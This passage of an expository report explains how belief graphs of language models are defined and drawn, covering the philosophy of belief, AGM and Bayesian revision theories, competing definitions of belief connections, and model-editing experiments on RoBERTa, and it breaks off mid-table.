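# Belief graphs of language models: how connections between a model's beliefs are defined, detected and drawn

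## What is meant by a model's beliefs and by a graph of them

In a belief graph of a language model, each point stands for a statement that the model accepts or rejects, and a line joins two points when the model's judgments of those statements are related in a specified way. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) drew such graphs in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* to see what else changes in a model when someone corrects one of its answers.

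The running example uses three statements from their paper: "A viper is a vertebrate", "A viper has a brain" and "A viper is venomous". Someone who learned that vipers are not vertebrates would have less reason to think that they have brains, but no new reason to doubt that they are venomous. A belief graph is a way to check whether a model's answers follow the same pattern. The check is useful because developers want to correct outdated or false answers in a trained model without damaging the true ones.

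### From a question to a confidence

A language model is a program that predicts text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how it does this. The program cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. At each layer, some information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list. The program uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" almost none.

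To get a belief out of this, a researcher can ask "True or false: a viper is a vertebrate" and look at the probabilities of two particular next tokens. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "True" gets 0.72, "False" gets 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that do not answer the question. The researcher drops the remainder and rescales:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90

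The model's verdict is "true" and its confidence is 0.90.

There are other ways to identify a model's beliefs. Hase and colleagues trained small models, with about 100 million parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), to output one of two labels, and took the more probable label as the belief. This is simple but coarse, because a fall in confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change of belief while a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. A researcher can also ask a present-day chat model to state a probability in its reply. These methods may give different results for the same model.

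In this report, a belief is a statement together with the truth value a model gives it when asked, and the model's confidence if the study measures it. The definition does not require the model to be conscious or sincere.

### Why researchers use the word

Hase and colleagues justify speaking of a model's beliefs by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked whether raccoons have beliefs. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Dennett (1995) argued that one might as well call the animal's state a belief, because someone who prefers "registration" or "data-structure" will still predict the animal's behaviour with the ordinary logic of belief. His argument draws on what he calls the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Dennett’s Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that he sometimes extends this stance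 even to a thermostat. Hase and colleagues adopt his "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)" sense of "belief".

Other philosophers set a stricter standard for belief than one that thermostats can meet. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, treat beliefs as states that an animal really has, whereas Dennett asks only that talk of beliefs should predict behaviour well. They require such a state to carry information without being tied to one reaction. The piping plover doesn't meet this requirement when it spots a predator near its nest. It can learn which visitors are dangerous, but it uses that information only to fake a broken wing. Birds that hide food use information more flexibly. In an example from Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), they return first for worms, which they prefer, but go to their peanuts instead once enough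 time has passed for the worms to rot.

Starzak and Newen also require some internal structure, so that an animal can represent one object as having several properties and one property as belonging to several objects. The animal must also be sensitive to new information, able to sort it and adjust older information to take account of it. Hase and colleagues add logical consistency when they summarise the list, but Starzak and Newen treat consistency as a principle that guides the adjustment and require it only "at least contextually". A state can meet all these requirements to different degrees, so it can be more or less belief-like.

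Starzak and Newen also discuss Donald Davidson's argument that a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other beliefs. On his view, a dog cannot believe that a squirrel is in the tree unless it also has endless beliefs about squirrels and trees. They reject the requirement of endless beliefs but keep a graded version of the argument, in which basic beliefs have few connections and beliefs that a speaker can put into words sit in a rich network of inferences. If that is right, an answer's connections are part of what makes it a belief, so drawing them can help establish which answers are beliefs.

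The models of 2021 often fell short of this standard. Hase and colleagues asked pairs of questions with the same meaning and got matching answers 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. They also tested rules such as "if a viper is a vertebrate, then it has a brain". When a model correctly accepted the first statement, it gave the right answer on the second 85.6% of the time. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models followed this reverse form of the rule only 16.5% of the time. The contrast suggests that they had often learned the two answers separately, without learning the link between them.

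Herrmann and Levinstein set conditions made for language models. They apply them to a representation inside the network, and the methods for finding one belong to a later section, but the conditions are useful as a general checklist:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mark true statements as true on topics where the model ought to know the answer. This restricts the test to settled questions, since nobody can grade a model on free will or string theory.
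- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and survive rewording.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and plants alike.
- **Use.** The model should actually draw on it in producing its output, so that tampering with it degrades the model's performance.

Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the common objection that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They argue that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Whether models do something similar is an empirical question, and they are open to the answer being no.

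### Whether one belief predicts many answers

Recent evidence suggests that stable beliefs can be found in a model from its behaviour alone, although Herrmann and Levinstein doubted this two years earlier. Economists usually elicit honest beliefs with bets, but this method seems to fail for a model, which cannot collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put bets and many other questions to nine models and tested whether a single hidden number could account for all the replies.

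The study used three kinds of uncertain case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. Every model received 16 prompts about each of 500 cases of each kind. Three prompts asked how likely the event was (as a number, on a verbal scale, and as a range). The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, and twelve of these came in matched sets of three that ought to get the same answer. For a patient who may have kidney disease, one prompt might ask the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another might ask whether to screen if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third might offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise.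 Anyone who maximises expected value will switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three.

The statistical model behind the test is deliberately plain. Each case *i* has one hidden number *z*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt *j*, the chance of a "yes" depends on it through

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*ᵢ), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The condition on βⱼ means that a higher belief can only make "yes" more likely. The numerical probability reports have *z*ᵢ as their average, which fixes the scale. Given *z*ᵢ, the model treats the sixteen replies as independent of each other, so *z*ᵢ has to carry everything they share. These restrictions are what give the test its bite, since a sufficiently flexible formula could squeeze any behaviour whatever out of one number.

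Smolin and Wilder fitted the prompt parameters on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variance. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the reply to the single request for a numerical probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined, which should reduce the number of requests needed to fill in a large graph.

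Earlier work had reported that models contradict themselves when the framing of a question changes. Smolin and Wilder also found this, but mostly in weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested for this, showed largely no such effects.

On Dennett's view, these results give considerable support to talk of beliefs, because attributing a belief to the model predicts what it will do, even under framings and in domains that were not used to fit the statistical model. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still decline to call these beliefs. A simple risk calculator with a few decision rules would presumably pass the same test. Two other limits matter more for belief graphs. The experiment covers uncertain cases, which the model reasons about afresh before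 each reply, rather than stored facts such as those about vipers. It also shows only that many answers about one proposition are consistent with one another, which supports treating a proposition as a node but gives no evidence about edges between different propositions.

### Whose belief it is

The main doubt about attributing beliefs to a model is whether a belief expressed in an answer belongs to the model, to a character it is playing, or to one particular conversation. A model learns from text by many authors who disagree with each other, and its training rewards it for predicting how each passage actually continues. When continuing a medieval bestiary, it may well generate claims about vipers that contradict the answers it would give in a biology quiz.

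Smolin and Wilder tested a mild version of this doubt, without any change of character. For each case, they sampled five separate lines of reasoning from each of two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and then drew five independent probability estimates from each line. Over 30 cases in each domain, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case was due to differences between the lines of reasoning. Replies from one line still predicted decisions made on another, though usually less well than replies from the same line did. The weights seem to fix part of a belief and the conversation the rest. The weights' share is probably larger for a plain fact like the viper's backbone than for a hard guess about a werewolf, but this experiment cannot settle that.

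Each point on a belief graph needs a label that gives the statement, the model, the exact wording of the prompt and anything else in the context, including any persona. "The model believes that a viper is venomous" is therefore incomplete. Two graphs drawn under different prompts may differ even though the model's weights are identical. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model starts every new conversation from the same state, so a researcher can easily keep the context constant by asking each question in a new conversation.

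### Nodes, edges, weights and degree

In the language of graph theory the points are nodes and the lines are edges. The three viper statements make three nodes.

A directed edge runs one way and is drawn as an arrow. Since all vertebrates have brains, "A viper is a vertebrate" leads to "A viper has a brain". The reverse does not hold, because an octopus has a brain but no backbone. So an ideal reasoner's graph has an arrow from the vertebrate node to the brain node and none back. It has no arrow between the vertebrate node and the venom node, because grass snakes are vertebrates without venom and scorpions are venomous but not vertebrates. An undirected edge, drawn without an arrowhead, suits a relation that is the same in both directions, such as a positive correlation between two answers.

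A weight is a number on an edge that gives the strength of the connection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher gets the model to reject "A viper is a vertebrate". Its confidence that a viper has a brain then drops from 0.95 to 0.40, and its confidence that a viper is venomous drops from 0.97 to 0.96. The arrows to these two beliefs have weights 0.55 and 0.01, the sizes of the drops. Most people would draw only the first arrow, but someone has to choose the threshold below which arrows are left out.

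The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it. In a directed graph, arrows out (out-degree) and arrows in (in-degree) are counted separately. With only the strong arrow drawn, the vertebrate node has out-degree 1 and in-degree 0, the brain node has out-degree 0 and in-degree 1, and the venom node has no edges. With a threshold of 0.005, the venom node would gain an arrow from the vertebrate node, which would then have out-degree 2 and look twice as influential.

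### Other diagrams with similar names

"Belief network" usually refers to a Bayesian belief network, not a graph of a language model's beliefs. *Ergo* (Beinlich and Herskovits, 1990) describes a Bayesian belief network as a directed graph without loops, whose nodes are variables and whose arrows represent probabilistic association. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In the paper's example, smoking and a recent visit to Asia affect the chances of lung cancer, bronchitis and tuberculosis, which in turn affect shortness of breath and chest X-ray results. A doctor enters her observations, and the program computes the probabilities of the other variables.

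Psychologists and political scientists also draw networks of human attitudes. The nodes are typically survey answers, and an edge means that people who give one answer tend to give the other.

Here, a belief graph describes a language model's answers. Unlike a Bayesian network, it can contain loops, because two answers may each affect the other. The user of a Bayesian network program such as Ergo draws the arrows and enters the probabilities, but the connections between a language model's answers come from training, and nobody wrote them down. A researcher must therefore decide what would count as finding a connection, then look for connections by experiment.

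## Theory: how a connection between two beliefs can be defined

There are at least seven ways to define a connection between two of a model's beliefs, and the same pair can be connected under one definition but not another. Hase and colleagues counted two beliefs as connected when changing one changes the other. A researcher can also check whether the model's answers vary together, or ask the model whether one statement implies the other. A purely logical definition depends only on whether the implication holds, regardless of what the model answers.

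### Seven definitions in one notation

Let A and B be two statements, and let conf(B; *c*, θ) be the confidence that a model with weights θ gives B when asked about it in context *c*. The context includes the wording of the question and any persona. P stands for the probabilities of an ideal reasoner, who makes no mistakes in logic but has to start from some background beliefs.

| Definition | A is connected to B if | Direction | Sign and strength | Relative to |
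|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A cannot be true unless B is true | One way, unless A and B are equivalent | A may entail B or not-B; no degrees | Logic, word meanings and any facts taken as given |
| Probabilistic relevance | P(B given A) − P(B given not-A) is not zero | Same sign both ways, but the size can differ | Both, from −1 to 1 | The reasoner's background beliefs |
| Avowed rule | conf("if A, then B"; *c*, θ) is above a threshold | One way | Strength is the confidence in the rule; a second question, about "if A, then not-B", gives the sign | Wording and context |
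| Correlation | The answers on A and B vary together over a sample | None | Both, from −1 to 1 | The prompts, personas or models in the sample |
| Premise dependence | conf(B; *c* plus A, θ) − conf(B; *c* plus not-A, θ) is not zero | One way | Both | Wording, context and the fixed weights |
| Update dependence | conf(B; *c*, θ′) − conf(B; *c*, θ) is not zero, where θ′ are the weights after an edit that changes the answer on A | One way | Both; positive if B moves the same way as A | Editing method, context and the starting answer on A |
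| Shared parameters | The answers on A and B depend on the same weights | Usually none | Depends on the measure; gradient similarity has both | The current weights and the measure |

Entailment and probabilistic relevance concern what ought to be connected. The other five describe the model.

Relevance has the same sign in both directions because A raises the probability of B exactly when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) · P(B), and that condition is symmetric in A and B. The size of the change can differ greatly between the two directions. Learning that an animal is a viper makes it almost certain that it is venomous, while learning that it is venomous makes it only slightly more likely to be a viper.

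A sign can also depend on the context. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, call the influence of A on B positive only if A never lowers the probability of B, whatever the values of the other relevant factors. An edge measured under one prompt does not meet that standard, so its sign holds only for that prompt.

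Supplying a premise and editing the weights can fail in different ways. A model can disbelieve a premise it is given. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that users can talk chatbots into some false claims but not others. So if supplying premise A has no effect on B, the model may not connect A to B, or it may not have accepted A.

An edit avoids this by forcing the answer on A, usually through a few steps of extra training. But it is unclear why a few steps that make "Cowboy Carter" the most likely continuation of "Beyoncé's latest album is" should make the model rationally revise all its other beliefs about Beyoncé. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out that ordinary training uses fixed data and never requires a model to revise its beliefs over time. They also note, as a hopeful sign, that models sometimes learn more from sources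 that have proved reliable. Until this question is settled, an edge found by editing describes both the model and the editing method.

### One set of answers, several graphs

As an invented example, let A be "The Earth goes round the Sun" and B be "The heart pumps blood round the body". A researcher samples 200 pairs of answers from one model, prompting it to answer as a modern schoolteacher for half of the pairs and as a medieval scholar for the other half.

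| | Accepts both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 samples | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0.375 |
| Schoolteacher (100) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Medieval scholar (100) | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 0 |

Over all 200 samples the model accepts A 60% of the time, B 60% of the time, and both 45% of the time. If the answers were unrelated, it would accept both 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The correlation divides the excess by the largest value it could have taken with these percentages:

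φ = (0.45 − 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375

Within each persona, the excess is zero. The schoolteacher accepts each statement 90% of the time and both 81% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.9. The scholar accepts each 30% of the time and both 9% of the time. The persona is a confounder, a third factor that affects both answers although neither depends on the other. A correlation graph of all the samples correctly shows an edge between A and B, while a graph of either persona's samples correctly shows none.

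The belief that the Earth goes round the Sun doesn't entail that the heart pumps blood round the body, and a sensible model would presumably reject the rule "if the first is true, then so is the second". So there is no edge between the two beliefs under either definition.

Premise dependence is less obvious. Suppose the researcher supplies A as a premise without naming the persona in the prompt. If the model treats the premise as a clue about who is speaking, the probability that the speaker is the schoolteacher rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The confidence in B is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. With not-A as the premise, the same calculation gives 0.375. The researcher sees a large effect of A on B, although no character in the experiment connects them. If the prompt names the persona, the effect should disappear.

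We can't tell from the counts what an edit would do. Changing the model's answer on A might leave B alone, or it might make the model answer more like the medieval scholar in general and so change B too. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues raise the related worry that an edit comes with no context, so nobody knows which of the characters a model can imitate has had its belief changed.

A connection can also exist without a correlation. If a model accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain" in all 200 samples, neither answer varies, so the correlation is undefined. The model may still endorse the rule that links the two beliefs, and editing one may change the other.

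### Conditional independence and the direction of an arrow

Statisticians call A and B conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning A gives no further information about B. In symbols,

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C)

where the vertical bar means "given". In the example, C is the persona. Bayesian networks, the doctor's diagrams of the previous section, rest on this idea. Henrion and Druzdzel note that, strictly speaking, it is the absence of an arrow that makes the claim, since a missing arrow asserts an independence.

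The arrows themselves are harder to justify. Anyone can write the probability of A and B together as P(A) · P(B | A), which suggests an arrow from A to B, or as P(B) · P(A | B), which suggests the reverse. The two products are always equal, so no quantity of data on A and B alone will favour one arrow over the other. A third variable often doesn't help. In each of these diagrams A and B are correlated, and in each they become independent given C:

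- A ← C → B
- A → C → B
- A ← C ← B

The persona data fit all three equally well. We know that the first is right only because the researcher chose the persona before asking the questions, and the table of counts doesn't show that order.

Correlations do reveal direction when two arrows meet, as in A → C ← B. Henrion and Druzdzel gave people a puzzle about Harry, who starts sneezing in the house of a new acquaintance. He may have a cold, or the house may have a cat, to which he is allergic. Before he sneezes, the two possibilities are unrelated. Once he has sneezed, paw-prints on the furniture make a cold less likely, because a cat would account for the sneeze. If he then hears a small dog barking next door, a cold becomes more likely, because the dog could account for the paw-prints. Two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known, and none of the three diagrams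 above has that pattern.

Filtering the replies can therefore create an edge between two beliefs. Suppose the researcher discards the 49 replies in which the medieval scholar rejects both statements, perhaps because they look like failures to follow the question. That leaves 9 replies that accept both, 21 that accept only A and 21 that accept only B. The correlation within the persona drops from 0 to −0.7, which adds a strong negative edge to the graph.

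### What entailment demands

If A entails B, a reasoner who accepts A must accept B, and one who rejects B must reject A. The reasoner's confidence in A, P(A), also cannot exceed P(B). But a reasoner who rejects A can either accept or reject B, so they can give up "A viper is a vertebrate" and keep "A viper has a brain" without breaking any rule of logic.

Logic also does not determine how to repair a contradiction. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish norms for beliefs held at one time from norms for changing beliefs over time. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not has to change something, but the norm for beliefs held at one time may not specify how. An edit to a model is a change over time, so judging its effects requires a theory of revision as well as a theory of consistency.

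### The AGM theory of belief revision

The classical theory of revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. A person's beliefs form a set K of sentences that already contains everything its members imply. No real person has such a set, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading it as what someone is committed to believing. Three operations change the set:

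- Expansion, K + A, adds A and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ A, removes A and as many other sentences as necessary to stop the rest from implying it.
- Revision, K ∗ A, adds A and keeps the result consistent. The reasoner first removes not-A and then adds A, so K ∗ A = (K ÷ not-A) + A.

Parikh explains in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* that new information is easy to absorb when it is consistent with the old beliefs and harder when it contradicts them. Suppose K contains "All vertebrates have brains", "A viper is a vertebrate" and therefore "A viper has a brain", and a reliable source reports that vipers have no brains. The reasoner has to give up either the general law or the claim that vipers are vertebrates. AGM's principle of losing as little as possible doesn't settle the choice, because either loss is small. Gärdenfors proposed ranking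 beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry. A law of nature usually ranks above a single fact, so she would keep the law and conclude that vipers are not vertebrates. With a different ranking, she could keep the claim that vipers are vertebrates and give up the law.

A list of accepted sentences therefore does not contain their order of entrenchment. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it.

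The edges of a belief graph can't be worked out from a list of the model's answers, however long, because two reasoners can hold the same beliefs with different connections between them. Before the news, Abe and Bob had the same nodes with the same truth values, but only Bob's graph had an arrow from the party to Ms Smith. Likewise, a reasoner who believes that vipers have brains only because they are vertebrates should drop that belief if she stops believing they are vertebrates, but someone who has dissected a viper should keep it.

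AGM theorists have studied these edges as dependence. Gärdenfors required that a revision leave intact every belief that is independent of the new information. Fariñas del Cerro and Herzig's *Belief change and dependence* showed that a contraction operation can be defined from a dependence relation, and that contraction can in turn be used to recover which beliefs are independent. *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to people like Abe and Bob, whose basic beliefs differ from their derived ones. This work supports update dependence by showing that, for an ideal reasoner, removing a belief and recording what changes is a legitimate way to find out what depends on it.

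The theory also supplies examples of bad graphs. Under one proposed rule for contraction, severe withdrawal, any two beliefs that are not logical truths are connected: giving up at least one of them means losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other. Her belief graph would have an arrow between every pair of nodes. Standard AGM avoids this extreme, but Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) recount Parikh's complaint that its postulates still allow a revision to disturb beliefs unrelated to the new information. Parikh's remedy uses a theorem that any set of formulas can be split into the smallest possible groups that share no vocabulary. New information about one group should then leave the others unchanged. Kourousias and Makinson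 (2007) report in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* that the standard AGM construction can violate this requirement.

AGM has other flaws as a standard for models. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists three common criticisms: AGM does not record which beliefs someone derived from other beliefs, always accepts new information, and puts no constraints on how one revision should depend on earlier ones. AGM also treats belief as all or nothing, while a model's confidence comes in degrees.

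### Bayesian conditioning

For degrees of belief, the usual standard is Bayesian. A reasoner who becomes certain of some evidence E replaces her old probability for each statement with its old probability given E. This is the Simple Principle of Conditionalization in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. With P_old for her probabilities before the evidence and P_new for those after it,

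P_new(S) = P_old(S | E)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule to evidence that is less than certain. If experience changes the probability of A directly, and changes other things only through A, then

P_new(B) = P(B | A) · P_new(A) + P(B | not-A) · (1 − P_new(A))

Subtracting the old probability of B from both sides gives

change in P(B) = change in P(A) × [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)]

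The expression in brackets is the measure of probabilistic relevance from the table of definitions, so it is a natural weight for the arrow from A to B.

*Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction* (2023) describes a prosecutor who believes that a defendant is guilty because he confessed, then finds out that someone extorted the confession. Neither "He confessed freely" nor "He is guilty" entails the other, so a graph of entailments has no edge between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks guilt is 90% likely if the confession was free and 30% likely if it was not. The arrow from "He confessed freely" to "He is guilty" then has weight 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If her confidence that he confessed freely falls from 0.95 to 0.05, her confidence in his guilt should fall by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, from 0.87 to 0.33.

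If A affects C only through B, the weight from A to C is the product of the weights from A to B and from B to C. Signs multiply too, as Henrion and Druzdzel say. For example, two arrows of weight 0.5 make an indirect effect of 0.25. A researcher who draws only arrows above 0.3 will then find that A changes B and B changes C but A does not change C, even in a perfectly rational agent. Update-transitivity is the share of such chains in which the first belief also changes the last. A low share is therefore weak evidence of incoherence unless the researcher accounts for effect sizes.

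### The web of belief

In their 1970 book *The Web of Belief*, W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian compared a person's beliefs to a web. A scientific hypothesis rarely implies a prediction on its own. As the lecture notes *Quine and Ullian, C3 and C4* summarise the argument, the prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with other beliefs, such as the belief that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of the other beliefs may be the one to give up.

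Graphs that join nodes in pairs cannot fully represent a belief that follows only from several others together. That would require edges that join several nodes at once. For example, "The hypothesis is true" and "The thermometer works" may together imply "It will read 80 degrees", though neither does alone. An arrow from the hypothesis to the reading is correct only while the reasoner trusts the thermometer. A pairwise graph can also miss a connection that only shows when two beliefs change together. The AGM literature calls a set of beliefs a kernel for B if the set implies B but no smaller part of it does. Anyone who wants to give up B has to remove at least one member of every kernel.

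Quine also placed logic and mathematics at the centre of the web and reports of observations at its edge. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that equating the centre with the beliefs people are least willing to revise misreads Quine. People are also reluctant to revise observations, because observations connect the whole system to experience, whereas they are reluctant to revise logic because doing so would disturb so many other beliefs. In a belief graph, a belief's resistance to change and the number of other beliefs that change with it are likewise separate measurements, so a model's answer might be very hard to edit and still have no outgoing arrows.

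### Whether anyone can say which edges are correct

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning as their gold standard and argue that, even by that standard, it is often impossible to say what a model should conclude from an edit. Three of the twelve problems they describe directly concern connections between beliefs.

One concerns background beliefs, which the raven paradox illustrates. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple fits the second statement, so seeing one ought to support the first, which seems absurd. The solution is that the strength of this support depends on how many objects the observer thinks she has yet to see. To use invented numbers, suppose every raven so far has been black and one object remains, with a 10% chance of being a non-black raven. Her confidence that all ravens are black is 0.90, and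 if the object turns out to be a green apple, it rises to 1. Now suppose ten objects remain, each with an independent 1% chance of being a non-black raven. Her confidence is again about 0.90, but one green apple raises it by less than 0.01. Two rational observers can therefore hold the same belief with the same confidence and still need very different weights on the arrow that leads to it.

The next problem is that an edit can be compatible with many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis suggested choosing the world most similar to our own, but it is unclear which of these is most similar. More ordinary edits can raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the model would have many possible addresses to choose from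 and little reason to prefer one.

Even in this case, some answers are wrong. If each man has one nationality, the model would be wrong to keep believing both that Obama is American and that Trudeau is Canadian, and its confidences in the two statements must not add up to more than 1. A researcher can test for that without deciding which man's nationality has changed. The correct label applies to the pair of beliefs, so it would be a mistake to require a separate label for each arrow.

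There are also probabilistic entailments that people can't label reliably. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. What probability should it then give to the species being venomous? Most people don't know enough to answer, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are bad at putting numbers on such uncertainty. Averaging their answers can make things worse. If half of them say 10% and half say 90%, the mean is 50%, which none of them believes.

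Whether beliefs about an animal's backbone and its venom should have an edge between them depends on what else is known about the animal. People know from the viper's bites that it is venomous, whatever they believe about its skeleton, so those two beliefs should have no edge. For an unknown species, the skeleton may be the only evidence about venom, so an edge is warranted.

These arguments rule out a single correct belief graph for judging every model, but they are much weaker against a graph that describes what a model does. If someone edits A and the model's confidence in B falls by 0.4, that is a fact about the model and the editing method, and a researcher can record it without knowing how far the confidence should have fallen. The researcher would need to know that to call the edge a mistake.

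As a remedy, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues suggest checking the model's relevant background beliefs before judging a surprising conclusion. Someone who finds that an edit to "A viper is a vertebrate" left "A viper has a brain" unchanged could check whether the model believes that all vertebrates have brains, and whether it has other grounds for believing that a viper has one. But the list of possibly relevant beliefs has no clear end. A handful of questions may be enough for ordinary edits, but no one could list the consequences of "The moon is made of cheese" for the Apollo missions, let alone for the history of the solar system.

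Another reply is to compare a model's probabilities after an update with its own earlier probabilities, as Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson did in work that Hase, Hofweber and colleagues discuss. If a model gave B a probability of 0.8 given A and 0.3 given not-A, then learning A should bring its confidence in B to 0.8. Those two earlier probabilities already reflect all the model's background beliefs, so the researcher doesn't have to list them. This seems the best general answer to the raven paradox and to the unlabelled vertebrate, if the model reports its conditional probabilities reliably.

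Both replies assume that a model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is true of only some language models. Norms of reason don't apply to a toaster, and they may not apply to a model trained only to continue text, because the function of its internal states is to help with prediction, whether or not they are true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of their function, and on this view the norms then apply. How far such training has gone in any particular model is unknown. When an edit fails to spread as it should, the cause may be the editing method or the model's reasoning, or the model may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote its training text.

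A test of self-consistency also misses connections that are consistent but wrong. Suppose a model gives a 99% probability to vipers being plants if they are venomous, then learns that they are venomous and concludes that they are plants. It passes the test. Detecting this kind of error requires a standard from outside the model, so Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct probabilities.

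## Editing experiments that draw the graph: change one belief and record what else changes

Hase and colleagues drew the original belief graphs by changing a model's answer to one statement, asking it about thousands of others, and drawing an arrow to every statement whose answer had changed. They had no standard for which connections were correct. An arrow shows update dependence, meaning that one answer changed when another was edited, whether or not the model was right to change it.

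In 2023, Hase, Diab and colleagues published a revised version of the 2021 paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, under the title *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*. The graph statistics are the same in both versions, except that the published one omits a count of the correct answers that became wrong after edits. The results are dated because the model, RoBERTa-base, has 125 million parameters, while many current models have more than 100 billion. But the method works on any model whose weights a researcher can change.

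*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) also uses the term "belief graph", but its edges link statements to the rules that constrain them and are drawn without editing.

### How to build the graph

Hase and colleagues built one graph from each of two datasets. FEVER consists of separate claims, such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears" (true) and "The Lion belongs to the genus Vulpes" (false). LeapOfThought consists of pairs like "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", in which the first statement is always true and determines whether the second is true. Both statements in each pair became nodes.

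RoBERTa-base cannot hold a conversation, so they first trained it to label statements true or false, using statements that don't appear in the graphs. It then labelled 78% of new FEVER claims correctly. On LeapOfThought, it got 94% of the first statements and 84% of the second statements right. They then took these steps:

1. Ask the model about every statement and store the answers.
2. Choose a statement *u* and train the model on it alone, with the opposite of its stored answer as the target. An ordinary optimiser, the standard program for adjusting weights in small steps, does this in up to 100 steps and may alter any weight in the model.
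3. Ask the edited model about every other statement.
4. Draw an arrow from *u* to each statement *v* whose answer differs from the stored one.
5. Restore the original weights and repeat with the next statement.

Restoring the weights after each edit matters because side effects accumulate. When Hase and colleagues corrected a single wrong answer on FEVER, 98.8% of the model's other answers stayed the same, but after ten corrections in a row, 91.9% did. On LeapOfThought, the share fell from 95.5% after one correction to 82.6% after ten.

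Much of their paper is about training a second neural network to make better edits. For the graphs, they made the edits with ordinary optimisers, because these worked at least as well as the second network for single edits to true-or-false answers and flipped the chosen answer every time in tests on both datasets.

The FEVER graph required 10,444 edits and about 109 million answers. It took 25 hours on one consumer graphics card, or about nine seconds per edit. The LeapOfThought graph took 17.5 hours. The number of answers grows with the square of the number of statements, so ten times as many statements would require a hundred times as many answers.

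### The two graphs

The densities and mean numbers of edges in the table below are calculated from the counts that Hase and colleagues report. A 95th percentile is the value that only 5% of nodes or edits exceed.

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Nodes without any edge | 0% | 0% |
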